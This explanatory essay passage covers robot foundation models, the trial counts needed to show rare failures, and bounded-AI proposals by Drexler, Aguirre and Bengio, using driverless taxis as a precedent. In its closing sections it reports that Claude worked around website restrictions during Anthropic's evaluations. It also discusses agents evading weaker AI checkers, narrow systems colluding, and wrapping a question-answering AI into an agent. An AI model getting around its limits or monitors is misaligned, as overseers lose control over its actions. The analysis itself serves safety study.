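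A data-centre processor runs the π0.7 model in 38 to 127 milliseconds, which is fast enough to control an arm. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) splits the work between a large model in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot.

### Sharing data between robot bodies

A laboratory's own robot data is usually scarce and specific to its machines. In *cross-embodiment training*, developers train one model on data from many different robot bodies. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) made this much easier by pooling more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot, in a project that involved 21 institutions. (Covariant had the same idea for picking arms in warehouses.)

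Physical Intelligence tested whether such data helps robots in homes they have never entered. It trained its model π0.5 (2025) on about 400 hours of housework by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. It then tested the model in three new homes, on jobs of two to five minutes such as putting dishes in the sink. The robots consistently made progress, but each score averaged only ten attempts and included credit for partly finished work.

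The researchers also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while holding the amount of data constant. Performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes. Removing the data from other types of robot made the results significantly worse. Removing the web data made no clear difference to the housework but made the robot worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object.

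Moving a skill to a different body is harder. *Gemini Robotics* covers adapting to robots with completely new shapes, and transferring motion between robots is a main theme of its successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). Ai and colleagues tried shirt folding on a pair of industrial arms without having collected any folding data for them. The arms were longer and heavier than those in the folding demonstrations, a bigger change than Wayve's move to a new model of car. The robot gripped the cloth from directly above instead of copying the tilted grip people had used on the lighter arms.

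The robot succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. They made only 30 attempts in total, so their true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 91%, and the robot could be noticeably better or worse than they are.

*π0.7* (2026) reports success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. It notes that with such varied data it is hard to tell which tasks are really new, because a similar movement may appear under another label. Whether a task is really new matters more for rare failures than for routine jobs like folding a shirt, because a model that recombines familiar movements may still fail when an event resembles nothing in its data.

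### A better start with less data

The Toyota Research Institute ran a blind test of how much general training helps, published as *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Researchers trained a broad model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks of their own. They compared models trained only on a single task with the broad model, both with and without further training on that task. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, model and conditions.

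After further training, the broad models did better overall than single-task models given the same task data, and they could match those models with fewer demonstrations. Without further training, the broad model was never clearly better than the single-task models in eight real-robot comparisons on tasks it had already trained on. It was clearly worse in three, though a data-processing error that the researchers found later may have held it back. General training therefore gave the models a better starting point for learning a task, but it didn't replace task-specific training.

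The company Generalist reports larger gains. In November 2025 its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* argued that robot models improve predictably with more data and computing power, as language models do. In April 2026 the company announced GEN-1, which learned first from half a million hours of human activity recorded with wearable devices, then from about an hour of robot data per task.

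| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are the better evidence for general training because they compare the same kind of model with and without it. Average success rose from 19% without general training to 64% with it. GEN-1 also added practice on the task and new techniques for running the model, so its further improvement can't be attributed to general training alone. Generalist published the percentages without the number of attempts.

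The amount of data needed per task has kept falling. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, tested a model on ten short tasks such as opening jars and zips. The model succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Five minutes of demonstrations and a very brief round of training raised that to 83%. Trial counts are again missing, but results from several groups using different methods now support the claims that general training gives a model a better start and reduces the data it needs.

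### Failures too rare for the tests

Pei (2026) points out in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* that readers can't reconstruct missing trial counts or error bars from a headline score. The number of trials matters even when a robot never fails. The table uses the formula from Waymo's crash statistics to show the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, when every attempt succeeds.

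| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Where a number like this appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Each average in *π0.5* |
| 50 | 5.8% | Each real-robot comparison in the Toyota study |
| 86 | 3.4% | GEN-1's run of shirt folding |
| 200 | 1.5% | GEN-1's run of box folding |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | GEN-1's run of block packing |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | None of these experiments |

The limits for GEN-1 are too favourable if Generalist picked its best runs. A run "without intervention" can also include mistakes that the robot corrected itself. Still, block packing must be far more reliable than 99%, since a robot that succeeded 99% of the time would have about one chance in 70 million of completing 1,800 attempts in a row.

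Showing that general training lowers a rare failure rate takes even more trials, because researchers have to compare two models. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing one failure in 1,000 from one in 2,000, they would need about 47,000 attempts with each model. At one box a minute, the attempts for each model would take one robot about a month of continuous work, or ten robots a little over three days. A company could afford this if each failure cost only a crushed box, so the missing evidence is much easier to collect than the equivalent for cars.

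Researchers can also stage unusual situations, much as radiology developers take rare cases from an archive. Suppose 1% of attempts involve something odd, such as a torn box or a strange shadow, and a robot fails 80% of those attempts and no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.8%. If general training cuts the failure rate in odd situations to 40%, the overall rate falls to 0.4%. Testing each model on 50 staged odd situations would usually reveal the difference.

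The Toyota researchers did something like this by changing the robots' working conditions. In simulation, on 16 tasks from the general training data, the broad models with further training clearly beat single-task models on three tasks in normal conditions and on ten in changed conditions. This is the best evidence that general training helps with a long tail. Fixing one fault at a time, as in Koopman's calculation, helps only with situations that have already occurred, whereas broad training could improve a robot's chances in many unlisted situations. But the researchers chose the changes themselves and made the tasks hard enough to produce many failures. Real surprises may be stranger, and improvement in dim light may not help a robot handle a torn box.

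General training can also introduce failures. On one of Toyota's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the broad model with further training succeeded only 33.5% of the time, well below the single-task model's rate. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved away from its starting position. Generalist's models improvise, which helps when a part slips but can go wrong when the user wants one exact procedure. After training only to put a single block in a bowl, GEN-1.5 sometimes sorted blocks by colour, which a factory might count as a fault.

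*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) found that performance also dropped drastically when the robot's hardware changed during testing, and that extra training data on such changes didn't solve the problem for most tasks. It proposes giving the model a record of its own recent failures. On a tube-insertion task with a normal success rate of 75%, this brought success back up to 20–25% after one failed attempt and to 50% after up to six.

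### Practice on the job

The clearest reductions in failure have come from practising a particular task. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence does this. The robot attempts the task, people label each attempt a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action leads to faster progress than that network predicted, the software labels it "positive". The robot's model trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and the developers then run it with the label set to "positive".

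This roughly halved failures on the hardest tasks and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. In a strict test of folding one shirt with the collar facing up, two rounds of 600 attempts produced a 97% success rate. Box assembly took two rounds of 960 attempts, some with human corrections, to reach about 90% success on its main stages. If each box assembly attempt took ten minutes, the time limit in the tests, they would total 320 hours of robot work. That is far less than the effort that went into driving, but a 90% success rate is also far below what a self-driving taxi needs.

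The π0.7 model later matched the specialised models on these tasks with no task-specific training of its own, but its general training included recordings of the specialised models practising. A version trained without recordings of robots' own attempts did worse on each of these tasks. General training thus let one model learn several jobs from practice that the specialised models still had to do first.

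How long the remaining work will take is uncertain. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the average failure rate on Generalist's three tasks fell from 36% to 1% in five months. If Karpathy's rule holds and that pace continues, the four more tenfold cuts needed to reach one failure in a million would take about 13 months. This is probably too optimistic for most jobs, because Generalist says some of the tasks it tried didn't reach a 99% success rate.

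### Scarce data, clumsy hands and chosen videos

Sceptics point out that the web has far less data on robot movements than text. Google's 13 robots each averaged fewer than 20 demonstrations a day. Wearable devices are a good answer to this problem because people can record their work without a robot. Generalist could not have collected its half a million hours of data by remote control. Even so, Waymo's 270 million driverless miles amount to about 18 million hours, assuming an average speed of 15 miles an hour. That is 36 times as many hours as Generalist has, all spent on a single job.

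The kind of data also matters. Pei cites a result in which 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves were more useful than 2 million hours of web video. In another result, using a 5:1 ratio of human to robot data worked less well than using a 2:1 ratio. So developers can't simply replace scarce robot data with unlimited video.

A related objection is that these robots lack real dexterity. Remote control of a many-jointed hand is slow and gives the operator little sense of force, so the demonstrations omit much of what a person feels. Pei found limited evidence that delicate skills transfer between hands of different shapes, or that hands stay reliable over long periods. Physical Intelligence's robots can do a surprising amount without fingers, such as folding shirts and peeling vegetables with simple two-jaw grippers, but this doesn't show that the same training would work for a hand with 20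 joints.

Finally, companies choose which videos to publish. This is much less of a problem for the Toyota study, because its trials were blind and randomised. The study supports the claims that general training gives robots a better start and reduces the data they need, but its results are more modest than those the companies announced.

### Robots at work

The longest reported runs last hours. Amin and colleagues' robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. GEN-1 packed sets of car parts for over an hour with no intervention.

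In 13 hours, the robot would have made about 234 espressos if each took the full 200 seconds that the tests allowed, and at a 90% success rate about 23 of them would have gone wrong. By one measure the robot still compares well with early driverless taxis, since Cruise's cars had a remote session about every 16 to 20 minutes, assuming an average of 15 miles an hour. But Waymo's taxis drive roughly 100,000 hours for each crash that injures someone, and no robot in these experiments has a record long enough to compare with that.

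Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows the company's models in paid use, including on a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with no operator inside, though someone may still be watching from outside. Most of the customers' robots shown relied on models running in the cloud, and some had network problems, which better training can't fix.

Each job had different problems, such as an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop or a part that landed in the wrong position. Every customer went through the same cycle of collecting demonstrations, training, testing and using the failures to decide what to collect next. After four days of this cycle, one company got a robot to smooth the edges of its own parts. Physical Intelligence says that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each still need "an entire company". So general training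 has shortened the cycle, but each new job still has to go through it.

### More controls than a car, and more goals

*Degrees of freedom* are the movements a machine can control independently. A car has two, steering and speed. The household robots in *π0.5* have 18 or 19: six joints and a gripper for each of two arms, three movements of the wheeled base, and one or two of the torso. The leading robot hands have 20 to 22 each, according to Pei, so a robot with two such hands on six-jointed arms would have more than 50.

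If a controller could choose among ten settings for each movement, a car with two movements would have 100 possible combinations at any moment, and a robot with 18 would have 10^18. These figures exaggerate the difference because many of a robot's joints move together. Pei describes a study of 1,827 factory procedures by the electronics company Xiaomi. Hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom gripped more reliably than simpler ones, but going beyond 23 added little benefit. Some finger joints moved so closely together that one motor could drive both.

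Household work also has no single goal. Ai and colleagues tested whether a robot could adapt to a changed goal by asking it to put rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what it had learned. The π0.7 model did much better than earlier models, which tended to repeat the familiar routine. To move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of another familiar task, it needed a second model to generate pictures of the intended result. A robot that could reliably carry out whatever a household asked would be much stronger evidence that general training works across jobs than a self-driving taxi, which does only one job however many destinations it reaches.

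Success with household robots would be weaker evidence about reliability at speed. A shirt stays where it is while a robot pauses, and a failed fold hurts nobody, so a good household robot might still be a dangerous driver. If household robots keep failing, the cause may be their hardware rather than their training. One maker claims that its robot hand lasts for more than 300,000 grasps, a number that a robot making one grasp every ten seconds for 16 hours a day would reach in 52 days.

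## Proposals to use bounded AI in place of general agents

A company using a broadly trained robot model still has to collect data, train and test for each new job. A single agent that could do every job would avoid that work, but some researchers think it would be too dangerous to build. They propose getting most of the same benefits from AI with built-in limits. The proposals limit different things, so driverless taxis are a better precedent for some of them than for others.

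### What each proposal limits

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes limiting the task each AI system does. Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. Each service does a stated job with stated resources and then stops. The collection as a whole is general because it includes services that develop new ones. When no existing system can do a job, other AI systems help to design, train and test one that can, so no single system has to do everything or improve itself.

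The safety argument depends on each task having an end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a wide range of long-term goals would give an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. A system whose only goal is to translate one sentence has no such reasons, however capable it is, and training that rewards working quickly and using few resources will discourage it from doing anything else. Drexler doesn't want to limit what the system knows. A translator only turns one text into another, but to do that well it may need to understand chemistry, sport and human motives.

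In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting AI systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls a system strong in autonomy if it can carry out long or complicated real-world tasks without much supervision. It is strong in generality if it can do many kinds of work, including work nobody trained it for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems with one or two of these properties, given enough care, and that systems with all three pose the most acute danger.

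Aguirre proposes legal limits on AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. Developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault. Ordinary liability would apply if they showed that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Governments would also ban any system that used more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training or 10^20 a second in use.

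*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that could answer questions on any subject but would have no goals and could act only by giving probabilities. The paper, from a team led by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions to escape human control, so removing any one of these would prevent most disasters caused by loss of control.

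One part of the Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. To estimate the chance of harm *H* from an action *a*, given data *D*, it would average over the theories *T*:

P(*H* | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(*H* | *a*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

The weight P(*T* | *D*) is higher for theories that fit the data and for those that are short. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight. Suppose two equally short theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a proposed drug trial a 2% chance of killing someone and the other gives it none. Averaging their predictions gives a 1% risk, whereas an ordinary neural network might settle on the harmless theory and estimate zero. The difference matters because Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the estimated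 risk is too high. The idea is still mostly a research plan. When they published it, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

| Proposal | What it limits | What can stay broad | Where a driverless taxi fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | The scope and duration of each task | Knowledge and training | One service, built from smaller ones such as perception |
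| Aguirre | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, plus computing power | One or two of the three properties | Allowed, under existing regulation and ordinary liability |
| Bengio and colleagues | Goals and actions | Knowledge and the range of questions | An agent, but perhaps a safe one because its abilities are narrow |

None of the three proposals relies mainly on limiting the conditions in which a system works, which is what a geofence does. Drexler comes closest, observing that driving software controls "particular cars, usually on particular streets".

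### How the proposals use driving

Drexler uses self-driving cars to argue that machines need not learn as individuals. If *N* cars pool their experience, developers gather it *N* times as fast and can spread the cost of training over *N* cars. A car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete. He also suggests how a car could anticipate that a child might follow a football into the road. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a driving system could draw on a separate model of human behaviour that had learned about them elsewhere. Waymo does something similar with Gemini, though Gemini is a very broad model, not a specialised component.

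Aguirre cites the self-driving car as an example of a system that is autonomous but narrow. By his definitions, a taxi that drives better than most people might also count as strong in intelligence. Its maker would then have to register it before training and get approval for an independently audited safety case before release, which is close to what California already requires.

In a note to the chapter *Engineering the future*, however, Aguirre concedes that driving is only "nominally a narrow task", because a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. This fits what Waymo did, but it complicates his plan, because if dangerous jobs need broad knowledge, developers may have to build a large general model before they can build a safe narrow one. Aguirre's limit on computing power counts the training of any larger model used to train a smaller one. Under his plan, a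 taxi company that relied on a model above the limit would therefore break the law even if its cars could only drive.

Bengio and colleagues say developers might be able to operate a narrow agent safely for autonomous driving, especially if it can take only driving actions, but they warn that even narrow systems could collude. A self-driving taxi acts to reach a destination, so it is evidence about agents with limits and does little to support the case for AI that only answers questions. Translation software is a better precedent for that kind of AI.

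### Whether agents would win anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues, partly on economic grounds, that AI limited to giving information will lose to AI that acts. A navigation app can give perfect directions, but somebody still has to drive. An office agent that needs ten seconds for each of 100 steps finishes in about 17 minutes, but the job takes nearly two hours if a person has to spend a minute approving each step.

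Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent, because every problem involves deciding what to do next. A system that can choose which examples to study or which calculation to run should learn more than one that can only use what it is given. This half of the argument is easier to answer, because choosing training examples gives a system very little power over the outside world. Developers could allow it without releasing an agent.

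The economic half of Gwern's argument is a serious problem for the Scientist AI, but less so for Drexler, whose services include agents with limited tasks. Drexler also distinguishes urgent decisions from important ones. Nobody has time to approve each movement of a defensive missile, but a government choosing a long-term strategy does, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer it several excellent options. AI that only advises can also save a lot of work, as it did in Swedish breast screening. But programmers have adopted agents that run code and try again by themselves, as Gwern would predict.

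Companies may also build general agents because customers will pay for them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes this argument and adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents offered "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide, partly because packing every ability into one system seemed needlessly complicated. Language models have weakened that argument, since one model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions. Drexler has accepted that language models make general agents easier to build than he expected, but points out that developers still adapt the models to particular jobs.

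In 2019, Drexler thought that somebody would probably build general agents unless others prevented it. So even if he is right that people don't need them, companies may still sell them. Aguirre wants the law to change what is profitable. Strict liability would give developers of general agents the same reason for caution that self-driving taxi companies already have.

A law that favours passive systems has to deal with how easily people can make them active. Bengio and colleagues explain how a simple program could do this to their own Scientist AI by asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. They would use a second copy to refuse dangerous requests, but they say technical measures also need the support of laws and treaties. Aguirre would count a system as passive only if it stayed that way under modest modification,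 and he admits that it may be hard to keep a very capable general system from becoming autonomous.

### Work that falls between services

Suppose a delivery to a small firm is going to be a day late. One service can read the supplier's email, another can rearrange shifts and a third can write to customers. But somebody still has to realise that the delay will leave two people with nothing to do on Thursday and break a promise to the firm's largest customer. Similarly, in radiology, somebody has to notice when a patient has a condition that none of the hospital's tools can detect.

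Drexler suggests a way to find the right service for a task and to detect when none exists. Software would represent each task and service as a *vector*, a long list of numbers that gives a position in an abstract space. Training would place each service close to the tasks it does well. The software could compare a request **u** with a service **v** by calculating **u**·**v** / (|**u**||**v**|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and usually near 0 when they are unrelated. Such a search can pick 100 close matches from more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower service that trains a new one.

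Bounded services could work well when somebody makes a request, but they don't help with a tumour that nobody asked the software to look for. A coordinating service could watch for such problems, break a large goal into steps and call other services to carry them out, but it would then look a lot like a general agent. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services might together behave like an agent even if none does so alone.

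Aguirre proposes combining limited components into a more general system while keeping people closely involved in its decisions. In the example of the late delivery, the office manager would do the coordinating. This is a reasonable division of labour, but human coordination uses up part of the saving, as it did at the mortgage start-up.

### Testing the argument from driving

The case for bounded AI that people draw from driverless taxis has five premises:

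1. A bounded system has done a hard job in the real world.
2. Its developers made it measurably safe.
3. The boundary helped to make it safe.
4. Developers can put similar boundaries around other valuable work.
5. The cost of doing so is bearable.

If all five are true, the argument goes, people can get most of the benefits of AI without general agents.

It is hard to deny that Waymo's bounded system has done a difficult job, even with remote staff on call. Because its training was partly general, the taxis are a good precedent for Drexler's services, whose knowledge can be broad, but they offer little support for proposals to avoid building general models altogether.

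The claim about measurable safety holds for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, but not yet for deaths, freeways or other companies' cars. Most other kinds of work lack the records that made this measurement possible.

There is less evidence that the boundary itself made the taxis safer. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, so its figures don't measure how the cars would have done elsewhere. Wayve's tests are more informative because its model drove far worse in a new country until it had local data. This suggests that keeping a car on familiar kinds of road prevents many failures. A boundary can't prevent failures inside it, such as Waymo's at roadworks, but a company can tighten the boundary after finding a fault.

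The fourth premise is the weakest. Translating a document has a clear beginning and end, and so does checking one kind of scan for one disease. Amazon could bound the movement of its shelves but not the variety of products on them. A software project is a fairly good boundary until the coding agent gets access to the web. A household robot or an office manager has no obvious boundary, because people keep asking for different things. In most of these cases, developers can bound part of the job and a person does the rest. Driving is unusual because developers can bound nearly all of it.

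Even if every premise behind these proposals were true, they would work only if people chose bounded systems over general agents. The example of machine translation suggests that narrow products can compete, but that they need broad training to do so.

### The cost of repeating driving for every occupation

GM's spending on Cruise, Waymo's last two funding rounds and Wayve's latest come to about $33 billion. The US government's 2018 Standard Occupational Classification lists 867 detailed occupations. Spending $33 billion on each would total about $29 trillion, more than a quarter of the world's annual output, which Aguirre puts at $100 trillion. Even at the $10 billion GM spent on Cruise, the total would be $8.7 trillion.

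These totals are far too high as forecasts. The $33 billion covers several companies' attempts at the same job and includes money Waymo raised to expand a service that already worked. Much of the early work on driving went into basic perception, which developers can now partly get from general models. Few occupations need a system nearly as reliable as a self-driving taxi. The classification also separates jobs that could share a system, such as taxi drivers, school-bus drivers and light-truck drivers. However, an occupation may include several tasks as different as reading scans and talking to patients, and each might need its own system, which would raise the totals.

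The figures below are the number of workers an occupation would need for a developer to recover a given development cost in ten years. This assumes that customers pay an automated service what they now pay workers, and that the developer keeps 13% of that after running costs, as in the earlier estimate for Waymo.

| Development cost | Annual payroll needed | Workers at $60,000 a year | Cost for all 867 occupations |
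|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | $25 billion | 409,000 | $29 trillion |
| $10 billion | $7.4 billion | 124,000 | $8.7 trillion |
| $100 million | $74 million | 1,240 | $87 billion |

Spending on the scale of self-driving cars could make sense for very large, fairly uniform kinds of work, such as trucking or customer service. High pay can make up for a small number of workers. At radiologists' average pay of $571,000, about 13,000 jobs would repay $10 billion, and the country employs more radiologists than that. This assumes that the system replaces the radiologist, which no collection of tools has yet done. Musical instrument repair and tuning, which has its own entry in the classification, is too small an occupation to justify such spending. Tasks that many occupations share, such as checking invoices, could also justify a large investment.

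The argument for bounded AI therefore depends heavily on whether the cost per job can fall to roughly that in the last row. The results from translation and robotics are encouraging because developers in those fields start from a general model and add fairly little training for each job. For construction or surgery, though, Physical Intelligence still expects each application to need its own company.

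### General models within strict limits

The cheapest way to bound AI is to restrict what an existing general model can do. A shop might give a model access to its order records and let it issue refunds, but not change prices or browse the web. This avoids most of the cost of building a separate system for each job, and the model's breadth may help it handle requests its developers didn't anticipate.

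Some limits on an AI model work even if nobody knows how often it fails. If a shop's payment software rejects any refund above $50 and stops issuing refunds once they total $2,000 in a day, the shop can't lose more than $2,000 a day, even if every refund is wrong. Engineers can test the $50 limit by submitting a refund for $51.

The limits don't improve the model's decisions. The model can still refuse a customer who deserves $40, or reveal a private address in a message it has permission to send. A limit for one shop also doesn't protect everyone else. If 1,000 shops use the same model and somebody finds a way to trick it, the shops could lose a total of $2 million in a day even if every limit works as intended.

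A second AI that checks the agent's actions can catch some of the mistakes that fixed limits allow. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 actions and the checker misses 1% of these attempts. If the two fail independently, a harmful action gets through once in a million actions. If the checker is a copy of the agent and misunderstands the same situations, the rate could stay close to one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent, since a clever agent might otherwise find a way past it.

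A self-driving taxi's software can do little besides drive, so its operators don't have to worry that it will get around the geofence by writing a program or persuading an employee. A restricted general model keeps all its other abilities, so its limits have to hold even when it looks for ways around them. During Anthropic's evaluations, Claude worked around restrictions on real websites.

Developers can reduce this risk by removing abilities as well as permissions. Drexler suggests distilling a large model into a smaller one for a single task, giving it only the information the task requires, and restoring it to a saved state afterwards so that it carries nothing over to the next job. Aguirre imagines developers devoting perhaps half their computing budget to general training and half to a narrower range of skills, so that the system can fall back on general knowledge in unusual cases. That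 should make the system more reliable, but it also leaves it with more abilities that the limits must contain.

These limits don't protect anyone from the original general model. Its developer can sell it to another customer without them, and a thief who copied it could use it without them too. Aguirre therefore wants to restrict the training of the largest models as well as their use. The shop can also remove its own limits. A manager who is tired of approving large refunds can raise the limit in a settings menu, whereas Waymo needs new test miles and official approval to extend its service in California.
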